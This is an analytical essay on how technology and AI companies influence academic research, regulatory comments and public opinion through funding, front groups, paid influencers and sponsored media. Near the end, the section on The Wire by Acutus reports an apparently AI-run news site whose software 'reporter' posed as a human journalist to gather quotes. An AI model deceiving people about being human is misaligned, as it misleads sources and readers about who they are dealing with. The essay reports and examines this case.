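The larger percentages leave out professors who published too little about their funding to classify. The count of direct funding excluded 118 of them, so the true share for all computer science could be anywhere from 29% to 73%. People who wrote about ethics were no more likely to have had direct company funding than AI professors in general. The 97% figure covers a whole career, so a professor who once did a summer internship counts the same as one whose laboratory depends on Google's grants.

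Abdalla and Abdalla compared technology companies to tobacco companies partly because colleagues who saw no problem with technology money had a "negative gut reaction" to tobacco money. They acknowledged that most people think technology companies have done more good than harm, and that a smoker's death is easier to trace to a product than damage to a democracy is. Academics also often cannot study these companies' systems without their cooperation, which makes it hard to refuse all ties. Above all, lawsuits forced tobacco companies to release their files, and nothing similar had happened to technology companies. Abdalla and Abdalla therefore argued that taking the money, or spending years around people with a company's outlook, would be enough to influence researchers, without claiming that the companies intended to influence academia.

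The study measured how common the ties were at four elite universities by 2020. It did not test whether professors with ties wrote different papers from those without them.

Companies also cite funding as a reason to dismiss research that criticizes them. Google has dismissed critical research by the Campaign for Accountability, a non-profit, on the grounds that Oracle, a Google rival, was paying for it.

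### Social media research

Bak-Coleman, West and colleagues (2026) came closer to testing whether industry ties are associated with research topics in *Industry Influence in High-Profile Social Media Research*. They examined 295 articles by 1,210 authors in *Science*, *Nature*, *PNAS* and several related journals. They checked whether each author had been funded or employed by Meta, X, Google or Microsoft, or had worked with the companies' staff. They counted a tie only if it fell within the journal's disclosure period, which ranges from three to five years.

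Of the articles, 49% had at least one such tie, but only 20% revealed one in the authors' affiliations, the acknowledgements or a formal statement. That gap is the "nearly one-third" in the headline of UCI School of Social Sciences' *Nearly one-third of social media research has undisclosed ties to industry* (2026). Of the 227 articles whose authors declared no competing interests, 42% had a tie.

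Most authors had no ties to the companies. The companies worked repeatedly with a small group, and a tenth of the authors accounted for 79% of the years of support. Members of that group also help decide what gets published. Editors with company ties handled about a third of the papers for which the journal named an academic editor, and the published articles disclosed none of those ties.

Bak-Coleman and colleagues also estimate that about 80% of the articles had at least one author, editor or reviewer with an industry tie. That figure is less certain, because they extrapolated it from 82 reviewers who had agreed to be named and may not be typical.

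About half the articles had ties to industry, but the share varied across the five subjects they covered. Ties were more common in research on why people share misinformation, much of which consists of experiments with false headlines, and rarer in research on how platforms work. This pattern is consistent with companies directing attention away from their products and towards their users. But the data cannot show whether company money changed researchers' interests, whether it went to researchers whose interests already suited the companies, or whether scientists who run experiments on users have more reason to work with company staff. Articles with ties also received about twice as much attention from other scholars, journalists and policymakers, but the data do not show why.

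The 49% could be too high as a measure of relevant ties, because the definition counts a scientist who wrote a paper with a Microsoft employee even if the article in question is about Twitter. Joint work was the most common kind of tie. The figure could also be too low as a measure of all ties. When the team checked editors' CVs, public records contained only 14% of the years in which a company had funded them, so the records must also be missing many of the authors' ties. The team disclosed its own ties, which include Microsoft funding for the research centre where two of its members work.

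### Access to data and permission to publish

Outsiders can rarely measure how a platform affects its users without data that only the company holds, and few universities can afford the computing power to train a large AI model. Companies can therefore influence research by choosing which researchers to help and on what terms.

In 2023 *Science* published a study which found that Facebook's algorithms were not major drivers of misinformation during the 2020 US election. Meta paid for the study, and several of its employees co-wrote it. *Is big tech harming society?* (Graham, 2024) presents it as an example of companies manipulating research about themselves. Critics objected that Facebook had changed its algorithm around the time of the election. According to Startup Daily, the researchers conceded that their results "might have been different" if Facebook had changed it differently, but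 maintained that the findings were correct. Academics could not have run the experiment without Meta's cooperation, so there was no independent version to compare it with.

Researchers can also hold good news and bad news to different standards of proof. Bak-Coleman and colleagues (2025) point to a Meta study of well-being in which researchers accepted a benefit if chance alone would produce such a result less than 10% of the time. In one of the 2020 election experiments, leaving the platform appeared to reduce votes for Donald Trump by 2.6%. Chance alone would produce such a result 1.5% of the time, or 7.6% after a correction for testing many outcomes at once. The experiment's researchers treated the effect as not significant, though it would have met the well-being study's threshold. The correction is good practice, but a reader who compared the two papers would get a lopsided picture of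 the platform.

Scientists who work for a company usually need its approval to publish, and sometimes to collect data. Four Meta employees gave Congress internal documents to support their allegation that the company had hidden research on risks to children. They said lawyers had advised researchers not to gather sensitive data, including data about children who used Meta's virtual reality headsets. Meta said any deletion of data would have been to protect minors' privacy.

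OpenAI faced a similar accusation in late 2025, when WIRED reported, citing four sources, that the company had become reluctant to publish research on AI's harm to the economy. Tom Cunningham, an economist on its research team, had left that September. According to eWeek's *OpenAI Researcher Leaves, Accusing Company of Silencing Research*, his farewell message described a tension between doing serious research and acting as OpenAI's "de facto advocacy arm". At least one other member of the team also left. Gizmodo's *OpenAI Accused of Self-Censoring Research That Paints AI In a Bad Light* noted that the team's head, Aaron Chatterji, reportedly answered to Chris Lehane, who ran OpenAI's public and political affairs. CleanTechnica's *OpenAI Pushing Propaganda Over Research, Researchers Who Quit Argue* (2025) quoted OpenAI's reply that it had only expanded the team's scope.

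Gizmodo's account does not name a paper that OpenAI blocked, which makes the charge hard to check. The charge does fit what Miles Brundage, formerly the company's head of policy research, said publicly when he left in 2024. He complained that OpenAI had become so prominent, and reviewed its publications "from so many different angles", that it was hard to write about every important topic. A company can review publications for ordinary reasons, such as confidentiality and fear of error, and still end up publishing less of what would embarrass it.

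OpenAI did address job losses in *Modeling an AI jobs transition*, which it published in April 2026 under the heading "Global Affairs". The report sorts 921 occupations, covering 148 million American jobs, by whether they face automation, reorganisation, growth or little change. It argues that a job will not necessarily disappear just because AI can do many of its tasks. That may well be right, but a company worried about taxes on automation would also like people to hear it, so the report cannot settle whether the economists who left were right about their team.

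### Comments to US regulators

Before a US agency issues a rule, it normally publishes a draft and must consider written comments, which anyone may submit. Agencies also ask for comments when gathering information. The legal scholar Wendy Wagner warned in 2010 of "information capture", in which well-resourced firms gain an advantage by submitting more technical material than anyone else can. AI companies seem well placed to do this because they know more about their systems than regulators do.

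In *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026) looked for signs of industry influence in public comments to 10 federal agencies. They started with 13,698 comments from 40 dockets, the public files in which agencies collect comments. They kept 2,664 after removing comments shorter than two pages, near-identical letters from mass campaigns, and files without readable text.

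The researchers used a language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, to extract citations from the comments, including links, footnotes and reference-list entries. They checked its output against 101 comments they had marked up by hand. The model found between 81% and 90% of the citations, depending on their form, and about four in five of those it reported were correct. The researchers sorted the sources into research articles, legal materials, government documents and websites, and the commenters into six types. Their statistical analysis controlled for comment length and for differences between dockets and between organisations.

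A business comment of typical length cited about four sources. The table shows how the other groups compared.

| Commenter | All citations, relative to business | Research articles, relative to business |
|---|---|---|
| Universities | 2.4 times | about 8 times |
| Civil society groups | 2.3 times | 3.4 times |
| Government bodies | 2.2 times | 5.6 times |
| Trade associations and coalitions | 1.7 times | no reliable difference |
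| Individuals | 0.6 times | 0.6 times |

Businesses cited less research than every group except individuals and trade associations, which does not fit the idea that they were flooding regulators with technical material. Most of their citations were to websites. Businesses sent more comments than any other group (709), but by the team's count they cited 748 research works in total, compared with 1,146 for universities and 1,302 for civil society groups. They were not unusual in citing themselves. Of the 38 organisations that produced more than half of all self-citations, 13 were civil society groups and 10 were businesses.

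Tran and colleagues say this record conflicts with the industry's calls for evidence-based policy, which they think may be a delaying tactic. The contrast is fair, although the 709 comments come from businesses of every kind, not only the AI developers and investors who made those calls.

The result depends partly on what the team counted. Trade associations usually speak for companies, but the team counted them separately from businesses. They cited legal sources at more than three times the rate businesses did, and government documents at more than twice the rate. Firms may leave the detailed argument to their associations. The team also excluded attachments such as reports and research papers, where a firm trying to overwhelm an agency with material might put it. Citations are also only a rough measure of technical content, because a developer that describes tests of its own model may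 tell a regulator a great deal without citing anyone.

A long list of sources does not make a comment balanced, because a campaign group could cite many studies and still omit those with contrary findings. Tran and colleagues describe civil society groups as "honest brokers", meaning experts who widen the range of options a policymaker considers, because these groups draw on many kinds of evidence. But the data do not record what each comment recommended or how it used its sources.

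The study measures only citations in regulatory dockets, and companies probably have a greater advantage elsewhere. It does not capture lobbyists' meetings with officials, newspaper interviews or executives' testimony to Congress, and Tran and colleagues think that industry has an enormous lead in all three. They also could not test whether the comments changed any rules, since many of the dockets have not led to one. Studies of other areas of US regulation have found that businesses' comments have a disproportionate effect on final rules. If that holds for AI, companies are having this effect without supplying much research.

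## Front groups and hidden sponsors

A front group is an organisation that presents itself as independent while a hidden sponsor funds or directs it. People may therefore mistake a company's argument for the view of parents, smokers or taxpayers. When a company signs a comment to a regulator, officials know whose interests the comment serves and can allow for them, which is much harder when the comment comes from a front group.

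### Why hiding the sponsor helps

Suppose a legislator thinks there is a 50% chance that a proposed AI rule would do more harm than good. An AI company might object to 95% of harmful rules but also to 90% of useful ones, because both kinds cost it money. Under Bayes' rule, its objection should therefore raise the legislator's estimate only to about 51%. An objection from a parents' group that objected to 80% of harmful rules and 20% of useful ones should raise the estimate to 80%. If the company secretly pays the parents' group to object, the legislator will raise the estimate to 80% when the evidence justifies only about 51%.

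*The Policy Dystopia Model*, a study of tobacco companies' political activity, describes how the companies built coalitions to provide "more credible platforms for their arguments". Allied groups also deflect criticism from health campaigners and help an industry respond to the media, according to *Corporate practices and health*.

Many campaigns do not hide their sponsors. Wood (2021) argues that people who study propaganda "fixate on the unseen". Terms such as "front group" imply that companies win support by concealing their interests, and critics who assume this can overlook open campaigns. The cigarette companies, for example, put their own names to the Frank Statement.

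### What happens when people find out

In *The Influence of Corporate Front-Group Stealth Campaigns*, Pfau, Haigh and colleagues (2007) tested how much a misleading name helps a corporate front group. Participants saw messages from groups whose names masked their sponsors' interests. Some later learned who was behind the messages, and some received a warning beforehand, a technique known as inoculation. The researchers expected the campaigns to work unless someone exposed them as deliberately misleading, in which case they would "boomerang" against the sponsors.

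The results largely supported this. The messages moved opinion in the sponsors' favour. When participants learned about the deception, the gain disappeared and they thought less of the companies. Warning people in advance gave them some protection.

PR Watch has spent years exposing front groups, and its *Tracking the Front Group "Boomerang"* advises companies to "put your name where you put your information". That advice follows only if people who see a front group's message are likely to learn who paid for it. If a million people see a front group's advertisement and 20,000 of them later read an article about its funding, the other 980,000 keep whatever opinion the advertisement gave them, so a company might reasonably take the risk.

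Exposing a hidden sponsor can also make people overcorrect. The legislator who learns that a company paid the parents' group should go back from 80% to about 51%. Someone who drops well below 50% is judging the rule by the company's dishonesty, which is mostly evidence about the company.

The experiment is more encouraging for sponsors than the experiments by Anand and colleagues, in which readers learned facts from sponsored content but did not change their policy preferences. The two teams tested different messages and measured different outcomes, so a front group's effect on opinion probably depends a good deal on the issue and on how much people already know about it.

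### The parts of a front group

A front group must be legally separate from its sponsor, and money can pass through several organisations before reaching it. For example, *New image, same tactics* reports that in 2020 the Australian Retailers Association signed an A$250,000 contract with the public relations firm Burson Cohn & Wolfe to lobby the government on e-cigarettes. The firm also had contracts with the tobacco company Philip Morris International. This links the tobacco company to the lobbying, although shopkeepers had their own reasons to want to sell e-cigarettes.

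Company filings may reveal who runs such an organisation even when they do not reveal its donors. Transformer's *The GOP consultancy at the heart of the industry's AI fight* used them to identify the legal president of Build American AI, the non-profit tied to the super PAC Leading the Future. She had been a managing director at Targeted Victory, a Republican consulting firm. The non-profit's executive director was once a vice president there, and one of the two men who run Leading the Future co-founded the firm. These shared backgrounds show how a few consultants can staff what look like several separate groups, although these two openly call themselves affiliated.

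A front group's name is meant to suggest a public cause. The tobacco industry created Get Government Off Our Back in the mid-1990s to fight proposed federal rules on tobacco, and the car industry opposed air pollution rules through Californians for Realistic Vehicle Standards. Neither name shows that an industry was behind the group.

*The Policy Dystopia Model* sorts the tobacco companies' allies by their reasons for joining them. Growers and distributors depended on cigarette sales. The companies could persuade bars, restaurants and petrol stations that their businesses did too. Other allies had no commercial link to tobacco, and the companies won them over by adopting their concerns, such as personal freedom or fair taxes. The paper found more than 50 such cases. These allies may have believed everything they said, which would have made them more convincing than a paid spokesman.

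Finally, the group has to decide how much to say about its funding. Complete secrecy is risky because discovery could destroy the group's credibility. Global Energy Monitor's *Front groups* notes that many companies have therefore chosen "selective disclosure", where a determined reader can find the sponsor but most people will not notice it. It also warns against assuming that every group that supports an industry's position is a front. Some smokers' rights groups and associations of bar workers may have started without help from the tobacco industry.

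### Real smokers and fake comments

The National Smokers' Alliance was a front group with real supporters. The public relations firm Burson-Marsteller set it up for Philip Morris in 1993, and by the mid-1990s it claimed about three million members. Many smokers already disliked smoking bans without any prompting from the industry. *Big tobacco's dirty tricks* explains that smokers' rights groups gave the industry networks it could mobilise quickly against restrictions. A politician who heard from members would have heard real anger, but might not have known that a cigarette company had organised them.

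In 2017 the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) proposed to repeal its net neutrality rules, which required internet providers to treat all traffic alike. American broadband companies paid for comments supporting the repeal, most of which were fake. The FCC received more than 22 million public comments in all, and *Fake Comments* (2021), a report by the New York Attorney General's office, concluded that nearly 18 million of them were fake.

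Broadband for America, an industry group funded by the largest internet providers, spent $4.2 million generating comments and letters in favour of repealing US net neutrality rules. It recruited anti-regulation groups to act as the campaign's public sponsors. It also hired marketing firms to find supporters by offering rewards such as gift cards, but nearly all of those firms made up the responses. They submitted more than 8.5 million comments under the names of real people who had not agreed to them.

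The investigators had the campaign's records, so its funding is documented. They found that the campaign's organisers had ignored warning signs of fraud, but did not find that the broadband companies knew about it. On the other side, a 19-year-old college student with no corporate sponsor used software to submit 7.7 million comments supporting net neutrality under invented names. An official who simply counted comments would have learned almost nothing about what the public wanted.

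### The Parents and Kids Safe AI Coalition

In 2025 OpenAI and other technology companies lobbied against a California bill on children's use of chatbots, which the child advocacy group Common Sense Media had co-sponsored. Governor Newsom vetoed the bill that October. Common Sense Media then proposed a ballot measure with similar rules, and OpenAI responded with a rival measure. On 9 January 2026 the two organizations announced that they had merged their measures into the Parents & Kids Safe AI Act.

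In KQED's *OpenAI and Common Sense Media Partner on New Kids AI Safety Ballot*, Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, said Common Sense Media had credibility with voters, lawmakers and parents, and that building trust mattered for OpenAI's "societal license to be able to operate". OpenAI was open about looking for a trusted partner.

OpenAI's support for the measure was public from the start. Common Sense Media (2026) named the company in the headline of its announcement, and Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI, Child Safety Group Back Compromise California Measure* (2026) covered the deal the same day. That month, the *Wall Street Journal* reported that OpenAI had pledged $10 million to promote the measure.

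But not all the organisations that the campaign later approached knew this. *OpenAI Built a Child Safety Coalition Around Rules It Stands to Profit* (Zukas, 2026) summarises the *San Francisco Standard*'s findings. Three OpenAI lawyers had formed a political action committee on 8 January, the day before the announcement. In February child-safety groups received emails describing the measure as "sponsored by Common Sense". After opponents objected, the measure's backers put it on hold and tried to get similar rules through the state legislature. In March the committee's public affairs firms wrote to groups again, asking them to endorse "core policy principles for AI child safety". The Parents and Kids Safe AI Coalition launched publicly on 17 March with 14 member organisations.

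| What people saw | Was OpenAI named? |
|---|---|
| Joint announcement, 9 January | Yes, in the headline |
| February emails to child-safety groups | Only in legally required small print on an attached flyer |
| March emails to child-safety groups | No |
| The coalition's home page and membership page | No |

Two of the 14 organisations resigned when they learned of OpenAI's involvement, and another learned of it only when the *Standard* called. Wilkins reports in *Nonprofit Research Groups Disturbed to Learn That OpenAI Has Secretly Been Funding* that Josh Golin, who runs the child advocacy group Fairplay, had already declined to join because of OpenAI's involvement. An unnamed non-profit leader told the *Standard* that the organisers were not exactly "outright lying" but that their emails were "pretty misleading". The emails also named state assembly members' offices as collaborators, but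 the members said they had not spoken to the coalition about any bill.

Some news coverage mentioned OpenAI but got its relationship to the coalition backwards. The Markkula Center for Applied Ethics' *OpenAI Joins Coalition to Help Keep Kids Safe When Using Artificial Intelligence* relays an NBC Bay Area report that the company was "joining forces" with the coalition. Viewers could have assumed that OpenAI had joined an existing group of parents.

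OpenAI's link to the coalition is documented, because its own lawyers set up the committee and the February flyer named the company. Gizmodo's *Group Pushing Age Verification Requirements for AI Turns Out to Be Sneakily* repeats the *Standard*'s finding that OpenAI was the only funder, and adds that the company did not answer its questions. The claim that OpenAI meant to mislead the groups is an inference. The company had announced its support for the measure months earlier, and even the *Standard* considered the coalition's principles fairly uncontroversial, if vague. But one sentence in the emails would have told the groups about OpenAI's role, and the company's name was missing from two rounds of emails and from the website. Tom Lyon, who studies corporate political influence at the University of Michigan, looked at the site and said it met the "classic definition of astroturfing".

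Critics have also suggested a private motive, because the measure would have required AI companies to work out their users' ages and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, chairs World, a company that sells identity checks. The only evidence for this motive is that the rule would suit World's business. Zukas makes this claim on the website of a company that sells VPNs, which people can use to get around age checks, so the claim is open to the same suspicion.

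### Age checks and the right to sue

OpenAI's campaign promoted one version of the argument that chatbots could harm children, in which companies should check users' ages, give parents more control and submit to independent audits. Common Sense Media listed eight main provisions of the joint measure, which left enforcement to the state attorney general.

In another version, families should be able to take a company to court if its chatbot harms their child. In March the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC) joined other groups in a letter asking OpenAI to withdraw the measure. EPIC (2026) said the measure was too narrow and would limit families' ability to sue. By then, at least seven families had sued OpenAI over suicides and psychiatric hospitalisations of teenagers, which they linked to ChatGPT.

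An attorney general has many other duties and may decide not to bring a case, whereas a family can sue without the state's permission. Besides winning compensation, lawsuits can force companies to hand over internal documents, which is how the public learned what cigarette makers had known. If families could not sue, less evidence about the risk might come out.

The ballot measure never reached voters, but many of its ideas went into a bill, SB 1119. In a letter of 28 August urging Newsom to sign it, OpenAI (2026) listed seven requirements it supported, including age checks, audits, parental tools and limits on targeted advertising, but did not mention liability or lawsuits. The company also cited its "leadership on the Parents & Kids Safe AI Act", so by then it was publicly claiming credit for the campaign.

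Newsom signed the bill on 10 September. Lecher (2026), in *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from 'addictive' social media*, reports that the law also limits how long minors can use chatbots and makes operators alert parents when a chatbot detects a threat of self-harm. Companies that fail to act could still face legal liability, but that term can cover penalties sought by the state as well as lawsuits by families, and the critics cared most about the lawsuits.

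OpenAI's statements show which version of the argument it wanted people to hear, but they are weaker evidence of what people heard, because news outlets also covered the lawsuits independently. When OpenAI and Common Sense Media announced their deal in January, KQED told its readers about the lawsuits and pointed out that the announcement had not mentioned them.

### Build American AI's million supporters

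It is clearer who is behind Build American AI than how much support it has. Axios' *AI industry-backed group to spend millions pushing regulation agenda* (2025) described it as an offshoot of Leading the Future before its first advertisements appeared. In Axios' *AI advocacy group touts 500,000 supporters* (February 2026), the group said it had signed up half a million "grassroots advocates" through online petitions and digital outreach, and hoped to have a million by the end of May. It said these advocates were calling congressional offices, signing petitions and writing to Congress.

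The group did not mention how much it had spent on finding its supporters. Transformer's *How to buy an AI 'grassroots' movement* found in advertising data from Google and Meta that by early March the group's sign-up advertisements had drawn 10 to 12 million views and cost $500,000 to $600,000. By then, Leading the Future's leaders were saying the list had close to a million names. If the advertisements brought in the first 500,000 supporters, each one cost $1.00 to $1.20, at least twice what the broadband campaign paid for a fake comment.

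The people on this list seem to have signed up themselves, unlike many of those named on the broadband comments, but it is less clear what they thought they were supporting. The advertisements asked them to help America "beat China" and keep AI jobs at home. One said that "Congress must act now", and another called for a national standard, which could appeal to someone who wanted stricter rules. Yet a template letter on the group's website asked legislators to "clear away unnecessary regulations", and the group's allies had backed efforts to overturn state AI laws. Someone who signed up because they wanted regulation could therefore be on a list that lobbyists cite against it.

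Campaigns of every kind advertise for supporters, so buying a list is not deceptive in itself. Calling the result "grassroots" is misleading because it implies that ordinary people started it. Even a million names would be less than half of one per cent of American adults, and would not be evidence of what the rest think. The number of people on the list who called a legislator after giving their details would better measure commitment, but the group's February announcement did not include it.

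A list of supporters can be useful to the group that holds it even if hardly any of them act. The model is Stand With Crypto, a non-profit that the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase created. It graded candidates on their support for the industry and organised local chapters to contact members of Congress. The crypto industry said it had mobilised 52 million people in 2023. Transformer argues that such numbers made it harder for politicians to reject the industry's demands without seeming to dismiss voters, and harder for journalists to report that few people based their vote on crypto. Build American AI evidently still sees some value in this approach. Axios reported that when the group announced its campaign for data centres in August 2026, with about $50 million in the bank, it listed "grassroots engagement" among the things it would pay for.

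Brad Carson, who co-leads the rival group Public First Action, called the supporter list "vaporware", meaning software that a company advertises but never delivers. His group presents its work as a fight against "Big Tech", but the only donor it had disclosed at the time was Anthropic, then worth $380 billion.

Humans First, another organisation critical of AI, brought together New Yorkers from the left and right in a church hall in March 2026. A month later it relaunched as a group of "grassroots conservatives" under Amy Kremer, a veteran of the Tea Party movement. The Washington Examiner's *From effective altruists to MAGA* questions the group's origins and links it to effective altruism, a movement whose donors have paid for much of the research on AI safety. The quick change of identity is a good reason to ask who decided on it and who is paying, but it does not by itself show that the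 group has a hidden sponsor.

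## Paid influencers and automated news sites

A front group has to find an audience, but a sponsor can skip that work by paying people who already have followers or by publishing its arguments on a website that looks like a newspaper. In the AI debate, both opponents and supporters of regulation have paid online creators, and a contractor for the super PAC Leading the Future used a news site with almost no human writers.

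### From client to post

In a paid-influencer campaign, a client such as a company or an advocacy group hires a marketing agency. The agency writes a brief that describes the target audience and the points to make, often with sample wording. It then offers the work to creators, who adapt the message and post it among their usual videos about cooking or football. Some agencies pay a fixed fee for each post. Others pay for results, such as clicks or sign-ups, which gives creators a reason to make a post alarming even if the client never asked for that.

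Viewers may not learn who paid for a post, for several reasons. If the client is a dark-money group, a label that names the group still doesn't reveal its donors. The agency may not tell creators who the client is. Creators may label a post as an advertisement without naming the client, or not label it at all. NewsGuard's *Pay to Say* (2026) describes a sting in which 35% of TikTok influencers agreed to promote candidates in the midterm elections without disclosing the payment. The offers did not concern AI, but the result suggests that sponsors can easily find influencers willing to conceal a payment.

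### Build American AI's lifestyle videos

Taylor Lorenz, a journalist who covers influencers and politics, learned about Build American AI's campaign when SM4, the agency running it, invited Lorenz to take part. WIRED published the resulting story in May 2026. *OpenAI, Palantir, Andreessen Horowitz-Funded Dark Money Network Pushed Deceptive, Unethical Influencer Ad* (2026), from the advocacy group Tech Oversight Project, reprinted long excerpts.

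The campaign had two phases. In early April, creators whose followers were mostly left-leaning women praised American AI in videos about family life. Megan Linke, who posts about children's sports, explained how AI helped her stay organised and added that "it's important we keep building it here in the US". Uche Madson told 412,000 Instagram followers that investment in American AI would help create jobs. Both women marked their posts as advertisements, but neither named Build American AI.

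The group then turned to China, and SM4 offered creators deals such as $5,000 for one TikTok video presenting China's progress in AI as a threat. In its briefing document, Build American AI said it now also wanted left-leaning political commentators, business and technology figures, and male lifestyle influencers. In the sample script, the creator says "I just learned" that China is working hard to overtake the US in AI, then warns that China could get personal data about the creator's children and take American jobs.

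A creator who read out that script would have misled people about where the worry came from, whether or not its claims about China were true. "I just learned" implies a personal discovery, but an agency had supplied the line. The script also used worries its audience already had. People often cite job losses and the misuse of personal data as objections to American AI companies, and the script presented both as reasons to want those companies to win.

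Build American AI's role is documented, since the brief and the sample lines came from the group, and several other creators confirmed to Lorenz that they had received similar offers. It is less clear how far the China message spread. Linke and Madson posted during the lifestyle phase, so their videos are not evidence that anyone accepted $5,000 to talk about China.

The Tech Oversight Project's headline also named OpenAI as a funder, but a spokesperson told WIRED that the company had no corporate affiliation with Build American AI or Leading the Future and had "not provided funding or any other support to them". In June the company added that its president, Greg Brockman, and his wife had supported Leading the Future in a personal capacity. Obsolete doubts that this separation means much, noting that Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, helped set up the super PAC, and that Build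 American AI's executive director referred to OpenAI as a funder in a text message to a journalist. Lehane says he is not involved in the super PAC's daily decisions. Brockman's donations are on the public record, but a text message that the company disputes is weak evidence that OpenAI itself paid.

A month after the WIRED story, *From dark money campaigns to official narratives* (2026), an article in the Chinese state newspaper People's Daily Online, used it in an account of how the United States "hypes" the threat from Chinese AI. But the payments are evidence only of how Build American AI spread its argument about China. China could be a serious competitor, or a danger, even if every influencer who mentioned it had taken money to do so.

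### Urban Legend's many clients

The agency Urban Legend works mostly with conservative influencers. In November 2026 Philip Dowdell reported in Model Republic that more than 80 of them had probably taken money to promote AI-related articles on X over more than a year. Model Republic belongs to the Midas Project, a non-profit that campaigns on AI companies' conduct, so it is not neutral in these disputes.

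Dowdell found the posts, more than 8,000 in all, through their shared tracking links. Most were unrelated to AI. He counted each web address the influencers promoted as one campaign, and at least two dozen campaigns concerned AI. Contract terms in an old version of Urban Legend's web application promised creators "fees for Conversions", meaning results such as clicks, sign-ups or donations. One influencer who had shared more than 100 of the links also posted an invitation that began "Wanna be a paid influencer?" These are good evidence of how the agency pays people, but they don't prove that it paid for any particular post. Urban Legend declined to comment.

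Udinmwen (2026), in *Influencers were paid to back Donald Trump's Nvidia AI chip export*, reported that the influencers had a combined reach of 14 million followers. Such totals usually overstate the audience, because many people follow several of the accounts and most followers never see a given post.

Some of the articles may have been advertisements too. Influencers promoted five articles from the website Trending Politics, which had filed four of them under "Sponsored" or "Sponsored Plus". Upward News, which sells what it calls "native editorial advertisements", ran an unsigned article praising the sale of Nvidia's H200 chips to China. Urban Legend created its first link to that article within two and a half hours of publication. A reader who clicked through to check an influencer's post could therefore have landed on another advertisement.

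Only three of the promoted articles, at most about one in eight, favoured caution about AI. Most of the rest took a pro-industry line, but they did not serve a single industry interest. Many attacked OpenAI and Anthropic as "woke" and insufficiently loyal to the Trump administration. Only one post named its sponsor, Build American AI, whose parent super PAC gets money from OpenAI's president. If that sponsor label was accurate, an agency working for a group with ties to OpenAI's leadership was also spreading attacks on OpenAI.

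The campaigns also promoted conflicting messages about China. Build American AI wanted Americans to fear losing to China, while other sponsors wanted them to accept the sale of advanced American chips there. Some influencers promoted articles by an adviser to Innovation Council Action, a dark-money group linked to David Sacks, who has advised President Trump on AI. The industry had several internal disputes, some between companies and some about how closely to follow the White House, so the campaigns did not present a single industry message.

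Tyler Johnston, who runs the Midas Project, had suspected something similar months earlier. In *Right-wing pundits suddenly hate an AI bill*, Johnston (2026) noted suspicious similarities in posts by more than a dozen conservative influencers, including Laura Loomer and Brad Parscale, against the AI OVERWATCH Act, a bill to keep advanced chips out of China. The case for payment in January was an inference based only on the posts' wording. Dowdell's tracking links are stronger evidence because they connect the posts to a particular firm, though usually not to a client.

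### The Wire by Acutus

In April 2026 Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the advocacy group Encode, received an email from a reporter called Michael Chen asking for comment on a story about an AI bill in Tennessee. Chen wrote from a generic address, had already chosen a headline and would accept only written answers. Calvin passed the email to Johnston, who could not find a reporter by that name at the publication, The Wire by Acutus.

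Johnston reports in *The reporters at this news site are AI bots* that Chen was almost certainly software. The site had published 94 articles since its launch on 29 December 2025, none with a byline or named editor. An AI-text detector classified 69% as entirely machine-written, 28% as partly machine-written, and the remaining three articles as human-written. Independent evidence came from the site's public code, which contained a button labelled "Generate Story Draft" and a box for questions that an "AI interviewer" should ask. The operators had published 42 of the articles even though an automated reviewer had marked them as needing revision.

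Some people who answered the site's questions did not know this. Joseph Fuller, a professor at Harvard Business School, wrote on LinkedIn that he was pleased to share his thoughts with "a production of a number of independent journalists". Chen had also written in February to PauseAI, which wants a halt to the most advanced AI development, according to the group's *Investigation reveals AI is being used to smear safety advocates*.

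About 15% of Acutus's articles dealt with AI. They criticised Anthropic, states that regulate AI, and the rhetoric of radical critics. The others favoured an odd mix of causes, including drug makers, cryptocurrency, cinemas and several Republican candidates for the Senate. Johnston thought the mix looked like a public relations firm's client list, and suggested the firm was Novus Public Affairs. Its president, Patrick Hynes, had written or shared two of the only four posts on X that linked to the site. Acutus had quoted Hynes as an outside expert, and had run articles that suited Novus clients such as the drug makers' trade association.

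Novus also lists Targeted Victory as a client. Targeted Victory is the Republican consulting firm that shares staff with Build American AI, and its chief executive co-founded the super PAC Leading the Future. Because the AI articles repeated the super PAC's arguments, Johnston suggested that Leading the Future might be behind them.

For that to be right, Novus must have run the site, it must have published the AI articles for Targeted Victory rather than someone else, and Targeted Victory must have been acting for Leading the Future. If a reader gives each step an 80% chance, assuming the earlier steps are true, the chance that all three are true is only about 51% (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8).

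The claim grew as others repeated it. Johnston wrote that the super PAC "may be using" Acutus. Landymore, in *AI Agents Linked to OpenAI Are Pretending to Be Human Journalists*, described the connections as circumstantial and "not a smoking gun", but the headline mentioned only OpenAI. PauseAI, which Acutus had criticised, called OpenAI the "likely backer".

Leading the Future then confirmed that a contractor had used Acutus, a claim that had until then depended on Johnston's reasoning. In a reply that Obsolete quotes, the super PAC said that it had not known about the site, that "a third-party vendor used it without our knowledge" and that it had ended its work with the vendor. The claim that the super PAC owned, funded or directed Acutus is still an inference from shared firms and similar messages. The super PAC's statement that it knew nothing is equally hard to check from outside.

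Plagiarism Today's *AI-Generated News Site Tied to PR Firm* found that Acutus had attracted almost no readers and had published nothing new since it was exposed. Its operators may also have hoped that newspapers would reprint its articles or that chatbots would draw on them, since the site offered its stories free to other publishers and gave AI companies' web crawlers generous access.

Running such a site also takes very little labour. At Acutus, the automated review of an article typically took 44 seconds. Plagiarism Today notes that NewsGuard's list of AI spam news sites has grown from 277 in June 2023 to more than 3,700. That count covers spam of every kind and does not show how many sites have political sponsors.

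Obsolete describes later findings about the same network. Johnston reported that automated accounts were boosting posts from groups that Leading the Future backed. Lorenz and Johnston then connected Build American AI to two X accounts that appeared to be on opposite sides of the AI debate. Johnston has a personal stake because, as he has written, an anonymous account from the same political operation had targeted him. Tom's Hardware's *News site linked to OpenAI super PAC sent bots posing as journalists* calls the Midas Project an AI safety non-profit, so the group is an opponent of the super PAC as well as an investigator. Its evidence should be checked for that reason, and much of the evidence about Acutus was in code that anyone could open in a browser.

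### Creators paid to warn about AI

Organisations worried about AI have recruited influencers too. The Frame Fellowship, based in San Francisco, teaches AI risk to people who make videos and other online content. Its call for applicants, *The Frame Fellowship*, offered flights, housing, meals and a stipend for eight weeks. One of its founders writes in *The quest to find the next big communicators in AI safety* that the first group, from January to March 2026, had 11 fellows. *Meet the Fellows* announces a second group of 14.

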